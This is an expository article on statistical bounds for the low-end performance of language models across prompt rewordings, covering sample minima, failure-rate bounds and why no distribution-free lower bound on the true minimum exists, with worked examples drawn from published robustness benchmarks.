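# Statistical guarantees on worst-case and tail performance over prompt distributions

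## What is being bounded, and over which population

The quality of a large language model's answer varies with the wording of the request, even when the meaning stays the same. A statistical guarantee on the low end of that variation is a claim, based on a limited number of tests, about how poorly the model does on untested prompts. For example, suppose a team writes the instruction for a summarising tool in ten wordings, runs the model on each, and gets scores from 0.52 to 0.91. A guarantee would address how low an eleventh wording could score.

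Before it can answer, the team has to know where the eleventh wording comes from, and whether "could" refers to the next wording to turn up, one wording in twenty, or the worst wording in existence. It also has to know what it averaged over to get a number like 0.52.

### The basic quantities

A *phrasing* is one wording of a request or instruction whose meaning stays fixed, so the team has ten phrasings of one instruction. To keep the meaning fixed, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires that variants keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. A low score on a faulty phrasing reflects a flaw in the phrasing rather than in the model. Faulty phrasings do more harm here than they do to an average because they collect among the lowest scores, which are the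 ones under study. For example, Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis on training models to tolerate rewording, discarded a template that asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for and accepted only "other location".

A *score* lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The *loss* is one minus the score, so a score of 0.52 is a loss of 0.48. The lowest scores are therefore the highest losses, and a lower bound on the score gives an upper bound on the loss.

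The *prompt population* is the set of prompts a claim is about, together with the probability of each. Suppose it contains 100 equally likely phrasings, of which 80 score 0.90, 14 score 0.60, five score 0.40 and one scores 0.10. The mean score is 0.825. Performance on the lowest-scoring prompts can be summarized in several ways, which give different numbers.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in this population |
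|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of the population scoring below a stated threshold | 6% for a threshold of 0.5 |
| Quantile | Score below which a stated share of the population lies | 0.40 for a share of 5% |
| Tail mean | Average loss over the worst stated share | 0.66 for the worst 5% |
| True minimum | Lowest score that occurs with positive probability | 0.10 |

To handle ties, we take the 5% quantile to be the smallest score such that at least 5% of the population scores at or below it. For losses, a quantile is also called value at risk, here 0.60 at the 95% level, and the tail mean is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The quantile does not depend on how low the scores below it are. If the worst phrasing scored 0 instead of 0.10, the 5% quantile of the scores would stay at 0.40, while CVaR would rise from 0.66 to 0.68. The true minimum (strictly, the essential infimum)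 excludes any wording that nobody ever uses, even if the model would score 0 on it, because that wording has probability zero.

The team sees ten draws, not the full list of 100. The lowest score among the draws, 0.52, is the *sample minimum*. What the team can infer from them depends on how a *prompt generator*, such as a paraphrasing model with its settings and filters, produced them. Draws are *independent* when the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. With a failure rate of 6%, two independent draws both fail with probability 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%.

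*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the joint distribution stay the same when the order of the draws changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives drawing without replacement from a finite set as a standard case. Such draws are identically distributed but not independent. Each draw from the 100 phrasings has a 6% chance of failing, but if the first fails, the chance for the second drops to 5 in 99, about 5.1%.

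A paraphrasing model can easily break both conditions. If the team asks for ten rewordings in one reply and gets mild edits first and odd ones later, a rewording's position in the list predicts how odd it is. Shuffling makes the ten exchangeable with one another, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with an eleventh that the team requests the following week.

Many methods in this field are *distribution-free*, meaning that their guarantees hold for any score distribution, provided only that the sample was drawn as the method assumes. A violation of that assumption often can't be detected from the scores.

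The *confidence level*, 1−δ, is the probability, over repeated draws of the sample, that the stated bound is true. If a hundred teams each drew their own phrasings and applied the same method with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most five of them to publish a false bound. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) stress that this probability applies to the method before anyone has seen data, not to a particular result. They give the example of a valid 95% method for predicting one of two labels that sometimes returns an empty set. An empty set is always wrong, but the method can still be right 95% of the time.

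### What counts as one draw

Three test designs produce tables of scores that look alike and support different claims.

Suppose a company has settled on one system prompt and wants to know how well it performs across customers' messages. The prompt is fixed, and each draw is one input, with its reference answer if the scoring needs one. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) addresses this setting, and its guarantees require test inputs drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use. A bound of this kind does not cover a reworded system prompt.

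The population can instead consist of phrasings of one request, so that each draw is a different way of asking for the same thing. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) repeats this design over many user queries, adding ten paraphrases to each original. The sample for any one query is therefore eleven phrasings, however many queries the benchmark contains.

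In the crossed design, every phrasing meets every input. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, set it out as a grid. Template $i$ on example $j$ gets a correctness score $Y_{ij}$ of 0 or 1, and the template's own score is its average over the $J$ examples:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}.$$

The quantiles are then taken over templates, and each template's score $S_i$ is already an average over its row of results. They interpret the 5% quantile of the $S_i$ as low-end performance for a user who knows nothing of prompt engineering, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could reach. The low-end interpretation fits someone who uses one poor template for many inputs. Someone who sends a single request gets the result in one cell of the grid, which can be far worse than the row's average.

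The crossed design also invites a miscount. Ten phrasings on 200 inputs give 2,000 scores, yet the sample still contains only ten draws from the population of phrasings. Messing's variance formula makes the cost visible. With the terms for temperature, choice of model and repeated calls left out, the variance of the overall mean over $N$ inputs and $V$ phrasings is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NV}.$$

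Testing more inputs shrinks the outer terms but not the middle one, which reflects variation between phrasings. If phrasings differ with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the team tests only one, its standard error stays above 0.05 however many inputs it tests. Messing treats both inputs and phrasings as random, so that the result generalises to the populations they were drawn from, and treats the model and the temperature as fixed because evaluators choose those deliberately. Other choices are legitimate, such as holding the inputs fixed and generalising over phrasings alone, but the evaluator has to state which of the two varies.

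### The worst average and the average worst

In a crossed grid of items and phrasings, "worst-case performance" can mean two different numbers, depending on whether one averages over items before or after taking the minimum over phrasings. For example, if there are two items and two phrasings, and the model solves a different item under each phrasing, averaging first gives 1/2 and taking the minimum first gives 0.

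| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Phrasing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum over phrasings | 0 | 0 | |

Both phrasings average 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is also 0.5 and wording makes no difference on this measure. The average of the minima is 0, because the model fails every item under at least one phrasing.

The average of the per-item minima is never larger than the lowest average of any single phrasing. On each item, every phrasing scores at least as much as the worst phrasing for that item, so every phrasing's average over the items is at least the average of the minima.

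Sadrieh's thesis measures something close to how much the two differ in practice. It compares the gap between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset (the global span) with the best-to-worst gap on each example, averaged over examples (the local span). One minus the ratio of global to local span gives the share of the per-example gap that comparing whole templates hides. That share is 100% in the toy grid. Across 11 test datasets and four fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on some datasets but was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly every example. A high share does not prove that certain wordings systematically suit certain examples, because answers that change randomly between wordings would also produce it. The share also fell from 66% to 41% between the smaller and the larger Qwen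 model, so the 54% average is not a safe estimate for much larger systems.

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 prompt templates. Accuracy averaged across subjects varied little between templates, but for most models the gap between the best and worst template within a single subject averaged around ten points.

The two measures are easy to confuse when citing other work. Sadrieh lists Cao and colleagues among those who compare the best and worst templates for a dataset, but Cao and colleagues take the lowest score for each query and then average those scores over queries. Their main figure may therefore be lower than the score of any single style of wording across the dataset.

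The number the team needs depends on who words the prompts. If the team will ship one of its ten instructions to all customers, the minimum of averages is the average performance of the worst instruction it could choose. If customers write their own requests, the per-request figures are the relevant ones, although each customer uses only one phrasing, which may not be the worst of the ten.

### Four kinds of claim

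"The lowest of our ten wordings scored 0.52" is a claim about the sample. Leaving aside noise in the scoring, it needs no statistics, and it gives no guarantee about other wordings. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between sample and population for ordinary accuracy. Its *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, on the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

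A claim about the population bounds one of the quantities in the first table above, at a stated confidence level. For example, *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a program that verifies a model's behaviour prompt by prompt, draws 300 prompts independently from a declared distribution of adversarial contexts concerning privacy. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of that distribution is risky for each of the five models tested. This lower bound remains valid because prompts that the program could not decide count as not risky. It establishes that failures are common, but a developer hoping to show that they are rare needs an upper bound.

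Such a bound becomes a *certificate* when it is published with its population, threshold, sample size and confidence level. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), its type of certificate covers only one distribution, determined jointly by the generating model, decoding settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, the certificate must be recomputed. The distribution can contain any content, including jailbreak attempts.

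The team originally asked about the next prompt, which is a separate question. If all eleven scores are exchangeable, the eleventh is no more likely than any other to be the lowest, so the chance that it falls below all ten is at most 1 in 11. This bound does not limit how far below 0.52 the score might land. The chance is also averaged over possible draws of all eleven prompts, so it can differ once the first ten scores are known. In the population of 100 phrasings, with independent draws, the chance of a new low is zero for a team that has already drawn the wording that scores 0.10, and 20% for a team whose ten wordings all scored 0.90.

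Finally, a claim can cover every possible prompt, including strings that no user will ever type. Sampling does not deliver this, but building the system in a particular way sometimes can. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) wraps a model in a filter that compares each proposed response with the probability $G(y)$ that a second model, the guide, gives to it, and rejects the response if the comparison fails, for up to $T$ attempts. For every prompt $x$, the probability that the wrapped system returns a response $y$ of length $N_y$ is then at most

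$$2^{kN_y}\cdot T\cdot G(y),$$

where $k$ sets how strict the filter is. With $k=1$, four attempts, a response of 20 tokens and a guide probability of $2^{-60}$, the bound is $2^{-38}$, or about 4 in a trillion. The prompt $x$ does not appear in the expression, so no cleverness in wording can raise the bound. What it limits is the chance of producing a particular text. It puts no floor under the quality of a summary, which is what the team with ten wordings wanted to know.

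## Why the lowest score keeps falling as more phrasings are sampled

The team with the summarising tool tested ten phrasings, and the lowest score was 0.52. If it tests ninety more, the lowest score can only fall or stay the same. The average, by contrast, settles near the population mean as the sample grows. The sample minimum moves towards the true minimum, but more slowly when the lowest scores are rare, because a small sample usually misses them.

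### The law of the sample minimum

Let $F(t)$ be the share of the prompt population that scores $t$ or lower. One random draw then scores above $t$ with probability $1-F(t)$. The lowest of $n$ draws is above $t$ only if every draw is, and for independent draws the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{minimum of } n > t) = (1-F(t))^n.$$

In the earlier population of 100 phrasings, 6% score below 0.5. The lowest score in ten draws is therefore at least 0.5 with probability $0.94^{10}$, or 54%. With a hundred draws, that probability falls to 0.2%.

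Adding up these probabilities over all thresholds gives the expected minimum, $\int_0^1 (1-F(t))^n\,dt$. The population has four distinct scores (0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90), so the integral reduces to

$$0.10 + 0.30\times 0.99^n + 0.20\times 0.94^n + 0.30\times 0.80^n.$$

Each term after the first is the gap between two neighbouring scores, multiplied by the probability that no draw lands below the gap.

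| Phrasings drawn | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

The model and the population are the same in every row, so the lowest sampled score falls from respectable to very poor only because the number of draws increases.

### New lows become rarer but never stop

If the draws are exchangeable and scores are continuous, so that no two draws tie, the chance that the eleventh phrasing sets a new low is exactly 1 in 11. Draw $n+1$ sets a new low with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1 in 101 for the 101st draw.

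These probabilities shrink, but their sum grows without limit. From the 11th draw to the 100th, the expected number of new lows is $1/11 + 1/12 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 2.3. Draws 101 to 1,000 add about 2.3 more, as does each further tenfold increase in the number of draws.

New lows keep arriving in every run, though this does not follow from their unlimited expected number alone. The lowest of $N$ draws is among the first ten with probability $10/N$. That is 10% for a hundred draws and 1% for a thousand, and it goes to zero as $N$ grows. A team that kept drawing would therefore eventually beat its current lowest score, and the same reasoning then applies to the new one.

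How far each new low falls depends on how the scores are distributed. If scores range evenly from 0.5 to 1, the expected minimum after $n$ draws is $0.5 + 0.5/(n+1)$, which is 0.545 for ten draws and 0.505 for a hundred. New lows keep appearing indefinitely, but all the draws after the tenth lower the expected minimum by less than 0.05 in total. If one phrasing in a thousand scored close to zero instead, the five-hundredth draw could bring the minimum close to zero. New lows arrive at the same rate in both populations, so counting them gives a team no information about how low the worst score is.

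The figure $1/(n+1)$ is also the average share of the population that scores below the sample minimum. For ten draws it is about 9%, and for a hundred about 1%. A "worst score" over ten phrasings therefore isn't directly comparable to one over a hundred, because they describe different parts of the distribution. The gap between best and worst also depends on sample size, since both ends move outwards as the sample grows. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) uses this gap, which it calls the spread, to measure sensitivity to formatting, and also plots accuracy over 500 formats for each of 30 tasks. For the same model, we should expect a wider spread from 500 formats than from ten.

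### Scores that often hit the floor

When each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, many scores tie, and the lowest score cannot fall further once the model has failed on one phrasing. If the model fails a question with probability $p$ on each draw, the question's lowest score is still 1 after $n$ draws with probability $(1-p)^n$.

A benchmark contains questions with very different values of $p$. A question that the model always gets wrong has the lowest possible score from the first draw. One that it gets wrong in half of all phrasings usually reaches that score within two or three draws, while one that it gets wrong in 1% of phrasings takes about a hundred. The average of the per-question minima therefore drops quickly at first, then slowly as the rare failures are sampled.

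*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports best-case and worst-case accuracy across wordings for 13 models on four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, GPT-4.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly on average across wordings. It answered 58.5% correctly under every wording tested and 85.7% correctly under at least one. It therefore got 14.3% wrong under every wording, and for another 27.2% the result depended on the wording.

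These failures cluster on particular questions. If every question had the same 26.3% chance of failure, only 40% would still be answered correctly under every wording after three wordings. Clustering slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because some of the 58.5% of questions answered correctly under every wording tested may fail under an untried one. Faghih and colleagues therefore describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds on instability.

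Sampling more phrasings also makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases automatically, using word overlap, a judge model and a model that tests whether two sentences imply each other. Human annotators agreed with the filter on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If each disagreement is a paraphrase that changed the question, and these occur at random, a set of eight paraphrases would contain at least one such paraphrase 15% of the time on TruthfulQA and 47% on GSM8K.

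A stricter filter that required two judge models to agree raised human agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. The difference between best-case and worst-case accuracy remained substantial, so faulty paraphrases probably don't explain most of it.

### Eleven phrasings of each query

Cao and colleagues tracked how the lowest score fell as they added phrasings one at a time. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases for their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, and people checked and revised every one for meaning and fluency. GPT-4-turbo then estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better than a reference answer, which also came from GPT-4-turbo. Scores range from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning parity with the reference.

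They tested ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all long superseded. Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored highest on the original wordings, averaged 29.18 across all eleven phrasings of each query. It averaged 54.86 on its best phrasing of each query and 9.38 on its worst. The other six models averaged between 4.22 and 8.73 on their worst phrasings.

For Llama-2-70B-chat they also published the worst score for every smaller number of phrasings. The last two columns below are arithmetic on their figures.

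| Phrasings | Mean worst score | Drop from the row above | Drop × phrasings already drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | | |
| 2 | 21.01 | 8.17 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 3.53 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 2.08 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 1.45 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 12.85 | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 11.95 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 10.53 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

The figure for five phrasings is the lowest score in a set of five, averaged over every possible set of five from the eleven. For example, with three scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the lowest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the estimate for two phrasings is their average, 0.57.

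This works because any five of eleven independent draws are also five independent draws. The lowest score in each set of five therefore has the same expected value as the minimum of five fresh draws. There are 462 such sets, and the average of their lowest scores has that expected value too, even though the sets overlap.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, prove the mirror image of this result, for the highest score among $k$ samples of generated code. Reversing the order of the scores gives the formula for the minimum. With the $n$ scores sorted from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(n)}$, the estimate is

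$$\hat m_k=\sum_{r=1}^{n-k+1}\frac{\binom{n-r}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(r)}.$$

The fraction is the share of sets in which the $r$-th lowest score is the minimum, so there is no need to list the sets. Qiu and colleagues also show that the variance of this estimate is at most $k/n$ times the variance from a single set of $k$ draws. For two phrasings out of eleven, the variance falls by at least 82%. For eleven out of eleven there is only one set, so the variance of the 9.38 figure is not reduced.

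The proof requires all eleven phrasings to come from the same population, which isn't quite true here. The original wording comes from an existing benchmark and the other ten from GPT-4. Five of the seven models scored higher on the original than on the average phrasing. Llama-2-70B-chat, for example, scored 32.23 on the original and 29.18 on average. Leaving the original out would lower that average only to about 28.9, so the effect on the curve is probably small. GPT-4 was also told to make its paraphrases diverse. If it made each one differ from the others, the set may include odder wordings than eleven independent draws would.

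### Whether the worst score converges

Cao and colleagues state that the best and worst scores "converge quickly", and on that basis they settled on ten paraphrases per query. The drops do shrink, from 8.17 to 0.55. But they would shrink for any population. Going from $n$ draws to $n+1$ lowers the expected minimum by

$$\int_0^1 (1-F(t))^n\,F(t)\,dt,$$

because the extra draw takes the minimum past $t$ only when it scores $t$ or less and all earlier draws scored more. Each further draw multiplies the expression inside the integral by $1-F(t)$, which is never more than 1, so the drop can't grow. The averages over sets behave the same way for any eleven numbers whatever.

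A flattening curve is therefore poor evidence that the lowest score is close to the true minimum. In the population of 100 phrasings, the eleventh draw lowers the expected minimum by only 0.016. A team that saw so small a drop might stop sampling, even though the expected minimum is still about 0.50 and the true minimum is 0.10.

The rate at which the drops shrink is more informative, and it suggests that the lowest score is not converging. From the sixth phrasing on, each drop is roughly 5.4 divided by the number of phrasings already drawn, as the last column of the table shows. Drops of this size add up to a logarithmic decline, which has no lower limit and reduces the lowest score by about 3.7 points each time the sample doubles.

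If this pattern continued beyond the table, the worst score would fall to about 5.5 at 22 phrasings and to zero at about sixty. The score can't go below zero, so the curve must level off eventually. It might flatten soon after eleven phrasings and settle near 8, or keep falling until fifty and settle near 1. Eleven phrasings aren't enough to tell which. Some of the decline may also come from noise, since the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance.

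RobustAlpacaEval still works as a comparison between models, because every model faced the same eleven phrasings. But "the lower bound of model performance" is too strong a description of the result, because 9.38 estimates the average minimum over eleven phrasings, and a user with a twelfth phrasing could get a lower score.

The number of draws also matters for a voting method that Cao and colleagues tested, in which the model reads all eleven phrasings and averages its next-word predictions to give one answer per query. Voting raised the worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat from 9.38 to 31.36, but the first figure is a minimum over eleven answers and the second is a minimum over one. A user who sends one phrasing without voting would score 29.18 on average, so the gain for that user is 2.18 points. For Llama-2-13B-chat, voting raised the worst score by 12.43 but lowered the average by 6.71. Cao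 and colleagues also did not measure how much the answer would change if a user started with a new wording and therefore a different set of paraphrases.

Finding the worst phrasing directly would reduce the need for large samples, but Cao and colleagues tried several methods and found no shortcut. They measured how improbable each prompt was under the model, trained a predictor on the model's internal states, and asked the model which of two phrasings would help it answer better. Given its own best and worst phrasing for a query, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 58.92% of the time, and the other three models they asked were close to chance. They also couldn't reuse one model's list of bad phrasings for another, because the seven models agreed only weakly on how to rank them. Newer models may be better at comparing their own prompts.

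### The size of the effect in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. They used three types of paraphrase, which changed the vocabulary, changed the syntax, or reworded the question freely. For each test, they took the type with the lowest accuracy and measured the drop from the original wording. The average drop across the six tests was 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both models from 2025.

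These drops are much smaller than the fall from 29.18 to 9.38, but they are based on the lowest average score for any one phrasing rather than the average of each question's lowest score. They therefore hide cases where one question flips from right to wrong while another flips from wrong to right. The breakdown by Romanou and colleagues shows that such flips are common. Across all types of alteration, differences between versions of the same question accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models, although this share includes any randomness in the answers.

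Word-level alterations cause larger drops, of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. Typing errors and stray spaces probably lower a model's score more than a clean paraphrase does. But this group contains at least five kinds of alteration, compared with three kinds of paraphrase, and the lowest of five results tends to be lower than the lowest of three simply because there are more of them.

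*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect for each model with one paraphrase and with five. It starts from factual questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. It then reports the share that the model got wrong under one paraphrase and the share it got wrong under at least one of five, ignoring paraphrases that a judge model considered different in meaning. For GPT-5, the share rose from 9.82% to 25.31% on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and from 4.50% to 11.94% on TruthfulQA.

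If all the SimpleQuestions items were equally likely to fail when paraphrased, about 40% of them would have failed on at least one of the five paraphrases. Fewer did, so failures cluster on certain items, as they do in the results of Faghih and colleagues. Even so, testing only one paraphrase per question would miss more than half of the failures found with five.

Yu and colleagues trained the model that wrote this experiment's paraphrases to cause failures, so the percentages are higher than ordinary rewording would produce. But the failure rate also rises from one paraphrase to five without that training. On TruthfulQA, an untrained paraphraser broke 34.01% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with one attempt and 73.68% with five, compared with 55.06% and 87.04% for the trained one. Two data points for each paraphraser are too few to tell how many more answers a sixth or a fiftieth paraphrase would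 break.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) has a fuller curve, but for the best scores rather than the lowest. It scores each model by its best result over several paraphrases of each answer option and tracks the accuracy gap between English and Spanish. The gap kept narrowing with more paraphrases, from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron 3 120B. Scores based on an extreme therefore still depend on the number of phrasings in models larger than Llama-2-70B-chat, though this curve doesn't measure the worst case.

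### Why no distribution-free lower bound can help

No formula that turns the team's ten scores into a floor under the true minimum, valid with 95% confidence for any population, is much better than one that always returns 0. Always returning 0 is valid because no score is below 0, but it is useless because it gives no information about the true minimum.

To prove this, let $L$ be a lower bound between 0 and 1, computed from $n$ independent scores. $L$ is valid if, for every population, it is at or below the true minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

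Take any population $P$, for example one in which every phrasing scores at least 0.5, and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of it with prompts that score zero. The new population $P_\varepsilon$ has a true minimum of 0, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Any positive $L$ is then an error, so $L$ is positive with probability at most $\delta$ when the sample comes from $P_\varepsilon$.

The team will often be unable to tell the two populations apart. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, a sample from $P_\varepsilon$ contains none of the zero-scoring prompts, and it is then an ordinary sample from $P$. Therefore

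$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\,P_P(L>0)\;\le\;P_{P_\varepsilon}(L>0)\;\le\;\delta,$$

where the subscript gives the population behind the sample. This holds for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ approaches 1, which leaves

$$P_P(L>0)\le\delta.$$

So even on the original population, where nothing scores below 0.5, the bound must equal zero with probability at least $1-\delta$. If 100 teams each tested a model on this population with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at least 95 of them to report a lower bound of 0.

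A larger sample doesn't help, because $\varepsilon$ can always be small enough that the sample will probably miss every zero. If one in a billion of all possible phrasings scores zero, a team that draws a million will miss all the zeros 99.9% of the time. $L$ may be positive in the remaining 5% of cases, but even then it needn't be informative. For example, a formula that returns 1 at random 5% of the time, and 0 otherwise, is valid at the 95% level.

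The team has seen a phrasing that scores 0.52, so it knows the true minimum is no higher than that. Without further assumptions, though, it can't use the sample to rule out a much lower score among the phrasings it hasn't tried.

The proof relies on the fact that an arbitrarily small share of prompts can move the true minimum from 0.5 to 0. Other measures of low-end performance are less sensitive to such prompts. Adding a share $\varepsilon$ of zero-scoring prompts raises a failure rate by at most $\varepsilon$ and the average loss over the worst 5% by at most $20\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, neither changes noticeably, so this argument doesn't rule out useful bounds on them.

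The expected minimum over a fixed number of draws is also steady, as long as that number is small compared with $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose one in a thousand phrasings of every RobustAlpacaEval query made Llama-2-70B-chat score zero, and the published curve described the rest. The expected worst score over eleven phrasings would be 9.28 instead of 9.38, a difference too small to notice. But over a thousand phrasings, the worst score would be zero for 63% of the queries.

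### The objection that real scores are well behaved

An evaluator may object that this proof relies on a contrived population, because real models aren't built to score disastrously on one phrasing out of a billion, and in practice scores vary fairly smoothly with wording.

If the evaluator is right, smoothness can support a bound once it is stated as a specific assumption. For example, the team could assume that scores near the minimum are not rare, so that for any distance $h$ up to 0.5, at least a share $2h$ of the population scores within $h$ of the true minimum. Scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 meet this condition. Under this assumption, the chance that all ten draws land more than 0.13 above the true minimum is at most $0.74^{10}$, or 4.9%. The team could therefore subtract 0.13 from its lowest score and publish a floor of 0.39 with 95% confidence.

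The floor is valid only if the assumption is true, which the ten scores can't confirm. If one phrasing in a thousand scored zero, both the assumption and the floor would be false, yet 99% of samples of ten would include no such phrasing. The certificate therefore has to include the assumption next to the sample size, along with a reason to believe it that doesn't come from the scores.

There is some reason to doubt it for language models. A model can refuse a request, or answer in a format that the scoring program can't read, and either can reduce its score to zero even if it does well on almost identical prompts. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions refused 31 of them, typically because explicit language triggered its safety mechanisms. If a refusal counts as zero, about one prompt in 1,740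 is a complete failure among otherwise ordinary results. A random sample of a hundred questions would have a 94% chance of missing all 31. These are different questions, not phrasings of one request, but they show that the kind of population the proof requires can occur in real data.

A team has alternatives to assuming smoothness. It can fit a curve to its lowest scores and extend it to rarer prompts, if it assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. Or it can restrict the population to a list of prompts short enough to test in full. The lowest score on the list is then the true minimum, apart from scoring noise, but the claim covers only the prompts on the list.

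## Bounding a failure rate or a quantile by counting

The team's ten scores limit how much of the population can lie below the lowest of them, though they can't give a lower bound on the true minimum. If half of all phrasings scored below 0.52, a sample of ten would miss all of those phrasings only about one time in a thousand. The team can therefore use counting to bound the share of phrasings that score below a given level, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

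### When no draw fails

Suppose the team fixes a threshold in advance and calls any score below it a failure. If the failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 40%, ten draws would all pass only 0.6% of the time, so ten passes are strong evidence against a rate that high. Lower rates are harder to rule out. The upper bound at confidence level $1-\delta$ is the rate at which ten passes would have a probability of exactly $\delta$. Solving $(1-p)^n=\delta$ gives

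$$p = 1-\delta^{1/n},$$

which for ten draws and $\delta = 0.05$ is 25.9%.

The same figure applies to the share of the population below the sample minimum, even though the team learns the minimum only from the data. If the population is ranked from worst to best, with ties broken at random, all ten draws miss the worst 25.9% with probability 5%. Otherwise, at least one draw lands there, and at most 25.9% of the population can score below the sample minimum. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 25.9% of phrasings score below 0.52.

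| Draws, none failing | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | 3 divided by the number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column uses the *rule of three*, a shortcut that works well above about thirty draws. It comes from taking logarithms of both sides of the equation. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, which gives $np = 3$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

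To plan a test, the team can solve the formula for $n$ and use the smallest integer that is at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of draws needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 90. Lowering the bound from 5% to 1% at the same confidence level takes about five times as many draws.

The share below the minimum of ten draws averages only 9%, or 1 in 11, well under the 25.9% bound at 95% confidence. Proschan, in a report for what is now NIST, distinguishes intervals that contain a stated proportion of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion a stated percentage of the time. For a 5% share below the minimum, the first kind requires 19 draws and the second, at 95% confidence, requires 59. A certificate needs the second kind because the team has only one sample and can't assume it is an average one.

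When ten draws all pass, no distribution-free method can give an upper bound on the failure rate below 25.9% at 95% confidence. If a method gave a bound of 20% and the true failure rate were 22%, ten draws would all pass 8% of the time, and the bound would be wrong each time. That is more than the 5% error rate allowed at this confidence level.

If the team draws without replacement from a finite list, the bound still holds but is slightly conservative. In the earlier population of 100 phrasings, six score below 0.5. Ten independent draws miss all six 53.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for ten draws without replacement.

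### When some draws fail

With $k$ failures among the $n$ draws, the upper bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when failures are few. Setting $k=0$ gives the zero-failure bound again. Two failures in ten draws give a bound of 50.7%, so the team couldn't rule out that half of all phrasings fail. With a hundred draws, one failure gives 4.7%, two give 6.2%, four give 8.9% and five give 10.2%.

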